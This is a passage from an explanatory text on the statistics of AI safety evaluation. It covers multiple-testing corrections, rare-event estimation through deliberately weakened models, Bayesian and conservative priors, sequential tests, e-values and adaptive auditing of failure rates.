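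The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error equally among the categories, as in the earlier example with ten topics. With 50 categories and a 5% limit overall, the evaluator rejects a claim only if its P-value is at most 0.1%. Two failures in 1,000 trials have a P-value of 0.47%, so the evaluator now needs three to reject the claim. This cuts the power against a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 26% to 8%. To restore 80% power, the evaluator would need about 6,700 trials in each category and would reject after five failures. The total would be about 336,000 trials, compared with 150,000 without the correction.

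Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a less strict method, the Simes correction. It ranks the P-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a higher threshold than the one before. With 50 categories, the evaluator can reject the claim that all 50 ceilings hold if the smallest P-value is at most 0.1%, or the second smallest is at most 0.2%, and so on. If five categories each had two failures, the fifth P-value of 0.47% would be below its threshold of 0.5%, so the evaluator could reject that claim, although the Bonferroni correction would reject none of the 50 individual claims. The basic Simes test does not identify which of the 50 is false.

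When the evaluator wants to show that rates are low, the need for a correction depends on the decision. They don't need one if they will approve a release only when all 50 categories pass. A category whose rate is above its ceiling has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the model has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing. If they instead report a separate conclusion for each category and want at most a 5% chance that any is wrong, they need about 69,000 trials without a failure in each category, rather than 30,000.

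Requiring no failures in any of the 50 categories also makes it very hard for safe models to pass. With 30,000 trials per category, a model that fails once in 100,000 uses in every category has about a 1 in 3 million chance of passing. Even at one failure in a million uses, its chance is only 22%. An evaluator who tests many categories therefore has to allow for some failures when planning the test, or they will reject nearly every model.

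### When failures are too rare to count

Direct counting becomes impractical at very low failure rates because it takes too many trials. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues consider how to tell a model that is 99.9% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to establish the first figure and 300,000 for the second.

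*Importance sampling* reduces the number of attempts needed by testing an altered version of the model that fails more often. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered version gives it once in ten. The evaluator counts each harmful answer from the altered version as a thousandth of a failure. In 1,000 attempts, the altered version will give the answer about 100 times. These add up to about a tenth of a failure in 1,000 attempts, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's rate.

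Angell and colleagues made models more harmful by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity as they answered. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* alters the model's weights instead, and estimates the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. After training, each estimate took only 128 samples from GPT-2, a small early language model, but the typical margin of error was a factor of about 16 in either direction. The events were appearances of particular words, which are easier to check for than harmful behaviour.

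The method depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose an agent leaks a password once in a million tasks and deletes a user's files once in 100,000, but the altered version only leaks passwords more often. A test of practical size would probably contain no deletions, so the estimated total failure rate would be about 1 in a million, 11 times too low. The confidence interval would not account for the missing deletions, because it reflects only the failures in the sample. Underestimating the failure rate favours the developer, so this is a serious weakness in a safety test.

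*Extrapolation* instead assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a roughly straight line as a model's safety training is reversed. Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the effect of this training by adjustable amounts. At a setting where failures were common, they measured the failure rate and how quickly it changed with the setting, then extended the trend back to the safer model. With about 1,000 graded answers per batch, plus an ungraded scan, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates they counted directly. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000.

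They also applied importance sampling to the same answers, which shows where each method fails. In one coding task, the altered model's failures included none of the original model's failing programs. Importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. For a version of the model saved earlier in training, the altered model reproduced 90% of the failures on the same task. There, importance sampling was 32% too high and extrapolation was five times too high. If the two methods disagreed, an evaluator would have reason to doubt the estimates but could not tell from the disagreement alone which one to trust. The experiments used only one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code.

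*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample failures more often without altering the model. The method pauses partly written answers and uses signals from inside the model to give more of the sampling budget to those that seem likely to end in failure.

All these methods produce estimates that can be too high or too low, whereas Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from zero to about 5%. Their search for harmful answers showed that the probability of getting one was at least 4 in 10 million. That would disprove a claimed maximum of 1 in 10 million for that prompt, but it cannot confirm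 any maximum, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. The grader was also crude, since it only looked for any of three chemical names.

An evaluator cannot put failures from an altered model into the binomial formula as if they came from the original. The evaluator has to weight the altered model's answers to estimate the original's failure rate. The weighted total has its own margin of error, and a few heavily weighted answers can dominate it. Most of these estimates also apply to only one prompt at a time.

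Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. An average over users would depend heavily on how many used wordings like the most harmful one.

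An evaluator can use a set of test prompts to estimate failures over a much larger number of uses by scoring each prompt on how likely it is to cause a failure and extrapolating from the highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that this usually predicts too many failures, which is safer than predicting too few. This bias can disappear if the test prompts miss a rare kind of request that often makes the model fail.

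## Adding prior evidence and the cost of mistakes

Evaluators usually know something about a model before they test it. They may have tested an earlier version at length, or seen whether the developer's previous claims were accurate. Significance tests and likelihood ratios don't use that knowledge, but Bayesian methods do. They give each possible failure rate a *prior probability* before the test and update it to a *posterior probability* afterwards.

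For two rates, the update is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose earlier evidence makes someone 99% sure that the model in the running example fails once in 10,000 conversations, and they assign the remaining 1% to a rate of 1 in 1,000. The prior odds are 99 to 1 for the claim. Two failures in 1,000 trials are about 41 times as likely at the higher rate, so the posterior odds are 99 to 41, or about 2.4 to 1 for the claim. The probability of the higher rate rises from 1% to 29%.

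### Why a small P-value can leave the claim probable

The same two failures gave a P-value of 0.0047, which rejects the claim at the 1% level. This does not contradict the posterior odds, because the P-value measures how rare the result is for a model at the ceiling, while the odds also depend on how common such models are. Two failures are rare for a model at the ceiling, but if 99 of every 100 models are at the ceiling, those models will still produce most of the two-failure results.

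The failures are still strong evidence against the claim, since they cut the odds in its favor from 99:1 to 2.4:1. A third failure would have made the higher rate about four times as probable as the claimed one.

The posterior also depends on which hypotheses are considered. In Christensen's example with hypotheses A, B and C, result 2 has a P-value of only 0.010 under A. If only A and B are considered and they start out equally probable, A has a probability of 83% after that result. If C is included, and A starts at 50% and B and C at 25% each, A ends at about 5% and C at 95%.

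Unlike a P-value, a posterior probability is the probability that a claim about the model is true. For instance, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports a 0.9 probability that at least one of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench would get a safe answer less than 2% of the time.

### How much the prior matters

Most people would consider more than two rates. The table shows the probability that the safety claim is true under four priors, before and after 1,000 trials. The third prior gives equal probability to each tenfold range of rates, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

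| Prior | Before the test | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on 1 in 10,000 and 1% on 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99.6% | 96% | 71% |
| 50% on each of those rates | 50% | 71% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Equal for each tenfold range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 50% | 71% | 9.4% | 0.47% |
| Equal for all rates from 0 to 100% | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.47% | 0.016% |

After two failures, the probability that the claim is true ranges from 0.016% to 71%, depending on which of the four priors is used. If there had been 200 failures in 100,000 trials, it would be practically zero under all four.

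Under the third prior, the claim has a posterior probability of 0.47%, the same as the P-value. With a prior of this kind, the two calculations are almost identical when there is at least one failure. People who read a P-value as the probability that the claim is true are therefore right only if their prior is similar to this one.

The fourth prior is uniform. It gives half its weight to failure rates above 50%, so it is less neutral than it may seem. Under this prior, the claim starts with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, and two failures make it slightly *more* probable because they rule out the very high rates. Christensen gives an extreme case of the same problem, Lindley's paradox. Suppose a quantity is either zero or positive, and someone spreads the prior for "positive" evenly over all positive numbers. They will accept zero whatever measurement they get, because nearly all the weight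 for "positive" lies on absurdly large values.

### Stating only part of the prior

Safety engineers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to use prior evidence without choosing a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that people often pick a complete prior because it is plausible or mathematically convenient, and so add assumptions they cannot justify. This does little harm when there are plenty of data, but it can be dangerous when there are few failures or none. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000". They then calculate the lowest posterior probability of the claim across all priors consistent with that statement.

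Suppose an evaluator makes that statement about the model in the running example, then sees no failures. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, the safe rate at which a run without failures is least likely. The other 10% sits just above the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the unsafe rate at which such a run is most likely. After n trials without a failure, the odds on the claim are at least

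(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n × (0.0001 − 0.00001))

These odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 8,300 trials, while the rule of three requires about 30,000. But if the evaluator were only 10% sure at the start that the rate was at most 1 in 100,000, they would need about 57,000 trials.

Zhao and colleagues did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Using standard confidence limits, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By Zhao and colleagues' calculation, assessors who were already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles without a fatality to become 95% sure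 that the cars were at least as safe. Assessors who started out 10% sure would need 476 million.

### What each failure costs

A fatality changes the worst case for a safe car, which is now that the car is as safe as the assessors think possible, because a fatality would then be extremely unlikely. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one fatality in a million billion miles. For a claimed ceiling of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, and 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal, their formula requires about 186 million miles without a fatality. One fatality raises this to 3.88 billion miles, about 21 times as many. With a uniform prior, one fatality raises the requirement only from about 727 million miles to 1.15 billion.

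Salako and Muhammad (2025) made a similar comparison in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, for software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 uses without failing. They first used a uniform prior, then kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rate and took the worst case.

| Failures seen | Trials needed with a uniform prior | Trials needed in the worst case |
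|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The choice of ranges also matters. The worst case puts all the weight of the lowest range on a failure rate of zero, which a single failure rules out. After that, further successes can show at best that the rate is at the top of the middle range. If the top of that range is above about 1 in 4,600 in this example, no number of successes will be enough.

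Developers often respond to a failure by fixing the fault and restarting the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

An update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and its maker then changes the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that assessors who are certain the new version is no worse need no more miles to make the same claim. Assessors who are 99% sure need about 19 million more, and those who are 80% sure need about 170 million more. That last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessors had a strong prior about the old version but have only 80% confidence that the new one is no worse.

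### When passing more tests lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens if assessors slightly doubt this assumption. They gave a 5% probability to positively correlated trials, in which passes tend to follow passes and failures tend to follow failures. As the software passed more trials, the worst-case probability that the claim was true rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

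A long run of passes can be easier to explain by correlation between the trials than by safety. If the trials are perfectly correlated, they all give the same result, so software that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 99.99% chance of passing every trial, however many there are. If the trials are independent, even software that is ten times safer, failing once in 100,000 uses, has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 of them.

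Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the trials are positively correlated. In the worst case, the probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 rises from 90% to about 93% after 20,000 passes, then falls to 87% after 100,000 and 47% after 300,000.

A small doubt about whether trials are independent can make a test nearly worthless. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) gives an example in which a system passes 100,000 trials. If the assessors are certain that the trials are independent, they can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If they think there is a 0.35% chance that the trials are positively correlated, they can be 99% sure only that it is below 1 in 10.

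Oddly, a few failures can help support the claim. If the trials were perfectly correlated, they would all pass or all fail, so a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. Enough further passes can then bring the probability that the claim is true close to 100%, although the number needed may be very large.

The fall in confidence also depends on the worst case excluding failure rates below 1 in 100,000. If the assessors assign some probability to a zero failure rate, the fall stops, because software without faults would also pass every trial. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assign that probability for a simple reactor protection system, but not for self-driving cars that use machine learning. It would be just as hard to defend for a language model. An evaluator in this position would learn more from checking whether the test prompts were too similar or too easy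 than from running more of them.

### Deciding what to do

Someone who thinks a claim is probably true may still have good reason not to act on it. In the running example, the claim is 71% likely to be true after two failures. If releasing an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, the expected cost of release is 0.29 × 100, or 29 times the cost of a delay, while the expected cost of waiting is 0.71 times the cost of a delay. The developer should therefore withhold the model. If an unsafe release would cost only twice as much as a delay, the same calculation would favour release.

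Kaur turns this reasoning into a threshold for the evidence. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Release is justified only if the posterior odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. Because the posterior odds are O₀ times the likelihood ratio, that ratio must be no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

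With prior odds of 1 to 99 and L = 100, τ is 0.99, so before the test, releasing the model is very slightly worse than withholding it. A test of 1,000 trials with no failures gives a ratio of 0.41, which justifies release. One failure in the same number of trials gives a ratio of 4.1, which justifies withholding the model, even though a 5% significance test would not reject the claim.

After two failures, the model would have to pass about 4,100 more trials to justify release. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and canceling that takes about 2,560 passes.

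In Kaur's example, a regulator treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, so the threshold is 0.01. Suppose the safe rate is half the unsafe rate. The regulator then needs at least 915 prompts without a failure if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Both calculations require a complete set of prior odds. Assessors who can state only part of a prior can use the worst case instead. In Salako and Muhammad's description, the assessors accept the software only if the lowest probability of future success consistent with their evidence is still high enough.

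### Where the prior comes from

Christensen thinks the main objection to Bayesian tests is that prior probabilities have no clear source. He replies that reasonable people with different priors will agree once they have enough data. With too little data they will still disagree, and he sees no reason to expect otherwise.

That answer is fair for scientists, who can wait for more data, but less satisfactory for a release decision, where the developer often knows most about the model and also gains most from a favourable prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks and later proved safe, lowered somewhat to allow for doubts about the records. Outsiders could check this figure only if developers published their earlier claims and how those claims turned out.

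Assessors have less to justify with conservative Bayesian inference, but what they still have to justify can decide the result. In the study of self-driving cars, changing one number in the prior from 90% to 10% raised the required distance from 69 million miles to 476 million. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that getting sound priors from experts is an open problem.

An evaluator can also report how strong a prior would have to be to support the claimed rate, and let others choose the prior. After two failures in 1,000 trials, the prior odds in favor of the claimed rate must have been above 41 to 1 for it to remain more probable than a rate of 1 in 1,000. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, release is justified only if those prior odds were about 4,100 to 1 or higher. A developer who still wanted to release the model would have to justify odds that high with evidence from outside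 the test.

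## Testing while failures are still coming in

Significance tests usually assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials before seeing any results. But evaluators often watch the results arrive, and may stop after an alarming failure or run more trials when the first batch is inconclusive. Either habit can make the test reject true claims more often than its stated level allows.

### Checking after every trial

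Suppose an evaluator recalculates P after every conversation and rejects the claim of "at most 1 in 10,000" as soon as P is 5% or lower. The evaluator will then reject the claim if the first failure comes within 512 conversations, the second within about 3,550, or the third within about 8,180. If the model fails at exactly the claimed ceiling, the chance of meeting the first condition is 5.0%, but the chance of meeting at least one of the first two is 8.6%. The chance of rejecting the true claim reaches 11% by 10,000 conversations and approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

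The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the complaint back to 1940, when William Feller noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception. Even so, in an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

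Checking the results just twice can raise the error rate above 5%. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 trials and will reject the claim if there are any failures. If there are none, they will run 3,000 more and reject the claim if there are at least two failures in all 3,500. The P-value at either threshold is 0.049, so each check would be a valid 5% test by itself, but together they reject a true claim 8.4% of the time. The 8.4% rate applies even to an evaluator who finds a failure in the first 500 trials and stops there, because the error rate depends on what they would have done after a different result.

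*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a clinical trial of 50 patients. The researchers tell their boss that the result is promising but inconclusive, and he orders a test on 30 more. He then hears that the P-value is 0.1 and cancels the order. Although the researchers tested only the 50 patients they had planned to, their P-value is no longer valid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial. Chugg and colleagues find this disturbing, since nobody can usually know what would have happened with different data.

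The ordinary binomial test remains valid under some stopping rules. For example, an evaluator could decide in advance to continue until the second failure. If it comes in the 707th conversation, the P-value is the chance of a second failure within 707 conversations. This equals the chance of two or more failures in 707 conversations, 0.0024, which is the P-value from the binomial test.

This holds only when the evaluator is trying to reject a safety claim. Suppose they want to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and the second failure comes on the 1,000th trial. The P-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1 in 100 is 0.0027 if they had planned 1,000 trials, but 0.0005 if they had planned to stop at the second failure. A reader therefore needs to know which plan they followed.

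### A score that stays valid

An evaluator who wants to check the results continually can use an *e-value*, a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet. The evaluator starts with one dollar and bets against the claim at odds that would be fair or worse if the claim were true. The more money they make, the stronger the evidence against the claim.

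To bet on a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 against the claimed ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and updates the likelihood ratio between the two rates after each trial. As before, each failure multiplies it by 10 and each pass by 0.9991. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the average multiplier is

0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.9991 = 1

At any lower failure rate, the average multiplier is below 1, so the bet is valid against every rate the claim allows.

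The table shows the score over the running example, with failures in the 212th and 707th conversations, and adds a second bet on a rate of 1 in 100. For that bet, each failure multiplies the score by 100 and each pass lowers it by about 1%.

| Trials so far | Latest result | Score for a bet on 1 in 1,000 | Score for a bet on 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | No failures yet | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 212 | First failure | 8.3 | 12 |
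| 706 | 494 more passes | 5.3 | 0.09 |
| 707 | Second failure | 53 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 293 more passes | 41 | 0.49 |

An evaluator using a 5% level rejects the claim if the score ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. The first bet's score reaches 20 at the 707th conversation, so the evaluator could have stopped there and skipped the remaining 293.

The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the claim is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. To see why, suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as the score reaches 20. If the claim is true, none of the bets is favourable, so the average final score is at most 1. If more than 5% of such tests ended with a score of 20 or more, those tests alone would bring the average above 1.

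With the bet on 1 in 1,000, the score reaches 20 if there are two failures within 1,789 trials or three within 4,347. One failure is never enough because it can raise the score to at most 10. These limits are stricter than those of a 5% significance test with a fixed number of trials. For example, two failures in 3,000 trials give a P-value of 0.037 but a final score of only 6.7.

Under the stricter limits, a model at the ceiling would reach a score of 20 only about 2.4% of the time. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that tests based on e-values often leave part of the permitted error unused in this way. In return, the evaluator can report an inconclusive score, and another team can continue the test later by running new trials and multiplying the two scores. The new team can choose a different bet after seeing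 the earlier results, provided they choose it before their own trials.

The evaluator must not replace the bet with whichever rate fits best at the end. Doing so caused no extra rejections in the earlier single test with a threshold of 8, but if the evaluator keeps checking, the ratio for the best-fitting rate will eventually pass any threshold, even if the claim is true.

An evaluator who is unsure which rate to bet on can divide the dollar among several. Putting half on 1 in 1,000 and half on 1 in 100 would have given a score of 31 after the second failure and 21 after 1,000 trials. Ramdas and colleagues stress that, unlike a Bayesian prior, these shares need not represent anyone's beliefs. A poor division makes the test less likely to detect an unsafe model, but it does not raise the chance of a false rejection above the stated limit.

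Glenn Shafer, a statistician who helped develop testing by betting, warns against reading too much into Ville's inequality. In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), he withdraws his earlier remark that the inequality "authorizes" researchers to continue a study whenever they like, because a theorem cannot authorise anything. The inequality does show that 1 divided by the highest score so far can serve as a P-value. In the running example, the highest score of 53 gives a P-value of 0.019, compared with 0.0047 for the test with a fixed number of trials.

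### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald had already based a test on the running likelihood ratio in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The evaluator rejects the claim if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. Brannath and Fischer note that the simplest e-value test is Wald's test without the lower limit.

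In the running example, an evaluator might set the limits at 20 and 0.2. A model with no failures reaches the lower limit after 1,788 trials, and each failure adds about 2,560 passes to the number needed. This test rejects the claim 1.9% of the time for a model at the ceiling and 80% of the time for a model that fails once in 1,000 trials. The test takes about 2,250 trials on average for the first model and 1,980 for the second. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 3,000 to get the same power, and it wrongly rejects the claim more often, 3.7% of the time.

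Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average at either of the two failure rates. The theorem does not cover failure rates in between. A model that fails once in 2,000 trials, five times the claimed ceiling, has a 41% chance of passing the first 1,788 trials and being accepted at that point.

In a 1947 review of Wald's book, Barnard asked statisticians to help scientists decide what to do after each batch of results, including whether to change the experiment. Ramdas and colleagues think that a stopping rule written in advance hides those decisions by making them all seem to follow from one plan. An e-value needs no such rule, because the limit on false rejections holds even if the evaluator stops when the budget runs out or a manager loses patience.

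A test can be valid at every stopping point and still need too many trials to be suitable for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that puts a margin of error around the observed failure rate and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the ceiling. The margin depends only on the number of trials, so it does not shrink when failures are rare. At 95% confidence, the test would need about 1,200 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 350 million to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

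When grading is the main expense, *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to let evaluators choose which answers to grade. A cheap model first predicts how bad each answer is. The evaluator then grades the most informative answers until the estimate is precise enough, and the confidence intervals stay valid throughout.

### The alternative inside a bet

Chugg and colleagues argue that an e-value can be evidence against a hypothesis even when no explicit alternative is given. Their argument bears on the dispute between Fisher and his critics over whether improbable data can refute a hypothesis without a stated alternative.

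Their example is file compression. Suppose someone claims that a string of 1,000 zeros and ones came from tosses of a fair coin. Under that claim, every string has the same tiny probability, so the probability of the observed string gives no reason to doubt the claim. But a compression program such as zip can shorten only a small share of strings by much. If the program shortens this string by 20 bits, the e-value is 2²⁰, about a million. Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev found in 2005 that compression programs could substantially compress the output of standard random number generators, which is strong evidence that the output was not random.

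The calculation still implies an alternative. If each string is given a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, the probabilities add up to at most 1. The e-value is the ratio of a string's probability under this scheme to its probability under fair coin tosses. Zip's probabilities only help to detect patterns that a fair coin would rarely produce, and nobody believes they describe how the string arose.

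Every e-value implies an alternative, in which the probability of each result is its probability under the claim times the factor by which that result multiplies the score. In the bet against the ceiling, a failure has a probability of 0.0001 under the claim and multiplies the score by 10, so its probability under the alternative is 0.001. The evaluator has bet on a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, whether or not they think it is the true rate.

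An evaluator could also use a bet to look for clusters of failures. Suppose they wait for a failure, then bet on the next trial as if its failure rate were 1 in 10. A second failure multiplies the score by 1,000, while a pass reduces it by 10%. If the failures had come in the 212th and 213th conversations, the score would have jumped to 1,000. That would be strong evidence against the claim that each conversation has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, regardless of earlier results. The evaluator doesn't have to believe the 1 in 10 rate or know why the failures clustered. But the score wouldn't show whether the model fails too often or the prompts were too similar.

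The alternative is sometimes hard to specify in advance. Suppose the grader rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 1, and the developer claims that the average is at most 0.0001. The evaluator can multiply the score by 1 + 9 × (harm − 0.0001) after each trial. An answer rated 1 multiplies the score by about 10, and one rated 0.5 by about 5.5. This bet is valid whatever the distribution of ratings, so the evaluator does not have to specify how often mild or severe failures would occur if the claim were false.

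These examples support part of each side's case. Pearson's followers were right that a test needs another set of probabilities to determine which results count against the claim. But the evaluator can choose those probabilities purely to make the test sensitive, and can reject the claim without accepting them as true. In the running example, the bet on 1 in 1,000 is enough to reject the ceiling, although the failures fit 1 in 500 slightly better.

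Vovk and Wang (2021) similarly write in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* that the alternative hypothesis becomes "superfluous to some degree". They interpret a large e-value much as Fisher interpreted a small P-value.

Because evaluators can choose their bets, two evaluators with the same data can report different scores, as the table shows. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. There are often several possible P-values too, but statisticians largely agree that the best test is the one with the most power. They agree less about which e-value is best. The usual choice is the one whose logarithm grows fastest on average if the alternative is true. When there is one specific alternative, that is the likelihood ratio.

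### What a low score means

A low e-value does not necessarily support the claim, because the evaluator may have bet poorly. In the extreme case, an evaluator who bets nothing keeps a score of 1 whatever happens, which is a valid e-value but provides no evidence either way.

Vovk and Wang use a scale from Jeffreys on which a score below 1 supports the hypothesis and a score between about 32 and 100 is very strong evidence against it. After 1,000 trials in the running example, the bet on 1 in 1,000 has a score of 41, which is very strong evidence against the safety claim. The bet on 1 in 100 has a score of 0.49, so the same two failures support the claim.

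Shafer's reading avoids this contradiction. He thinks a low score suggests that the hypothesis describes the data better than the implied alternative, but nobody may have had reason to consider that alternative. A low score may only be a reason to try a different bet next time. In the running example, the score of 0.49 shows that 1 in 100 explains the data slightly worse than the ceiling, but it doesn't show how well the rates in between explain the data.

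Chugg and colleagues set two conditions for treating a low e-value as support. First, 1 divided by the score must itself be an e-value against the opposing hypothesis. Second, that hypothesis must be a serious account of the world, which rules out the zip probabilities. The bet on 1 in 1,000 can meet both conditions. Its inverse is a bet against "at least 1 in 1,000", in which each pass raises the score by about 0.09% and each failure divides it by 10. After 3,327 passes without a failure, this inverse score reaches 20, and the evaluator can reject "at least 1 in 1,000" at the 5% level. But the evaluator cannot conclude that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, because such a run would also be fairly likely at a rate of 1 in 5,000.

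### Letting the results guide the search

Evaluators often use early results to decide what to test next and when to stop. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, they may ask it more chemistry questions. The overall error rate in such a test is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, because the evaluator has deliberately looked for hard cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can establish.

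The auditor tests two opposed hypotheses. The *model's null* is that the model meets a performance threshold in every group of cases that makes up at least a given share of its use (5% in the experiments). The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will find, within a set budget, groups where the model falls below the threshold. The model fails the audit if the auditor rejects the first hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if the auditor rejects the second.

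The auditor picks a group, draws a case from it, grades the answer and updates a score against the model's null. The auditor can change the bet each time because they choose it before seeing the next answer. The score against the auditor's null starts only when the budget has run out, because the auditor might still find a weak group until then. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do better than chance before that point. They also show that using both scores needs no correction for multiple tests, since the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

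The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test, with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85% correct. In the versions with a weakness, accuracy was lower in chemistry, ranging from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. Each method was run 100 times, with up to 250 questions per run.

The adaptive auditor used a small neural network to predict from each question's text whether the model would do badly on it. It detected weaknesses more often than auditors that sampled evenly across known groups or trained their predictor beforehand. The best version also learned how large a failure rate to bet on, and spread its bets over the times when it might find the weak group. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start needed only 15 to 25 questions to detect the weakness. When the model had no weakness, none of the methods reported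 one.

The second experiment audited a real system that extracts information such as housing needs and substance use from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. In 40 runs of up to 400 comparisons, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The method that did best in the first experiment again had the most power among the adaptive methods.

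A pass depends heavily on how good the auditor is. In the first experiment, the less adaptive auditors often passed models that had a weakness, because they failed to find it. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but warn against taking them as proof that a model is reliable everywhere. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only if the auditor is certain to find any weak group eventually and has an unlimited budget.

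Twenty observations can be enough in these experiments because the threshold allows many errors. If the auditor bets on 60% accuracy against a threshold of 85%, each wrong answer multiplies the score by 2.7 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.71, so eight wrong answers in 20 bring it to 39. If the claimed failure rate were at most 1 in 10,000, the auditor would rarely see any failures. Even a model that fails once in 1,000 trials, ten times as often as claimed, has a 98% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure.

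Passing such a model would take far longer. Even the boldest bet, that the model never fails, would require 29,956 tests in a row without a failure to reject a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more, and a single failure would reduce the bet's score to zero.

An adaptive audit also tests a stricter claim than a ceiling on the overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 500 medical conversations, which make up 5% of its use, and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An auditor who focuses on medical conversations could show that the model exceeds the ceiling there, but the developer's claim about overall use would still be true.

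## What else could explain the failures

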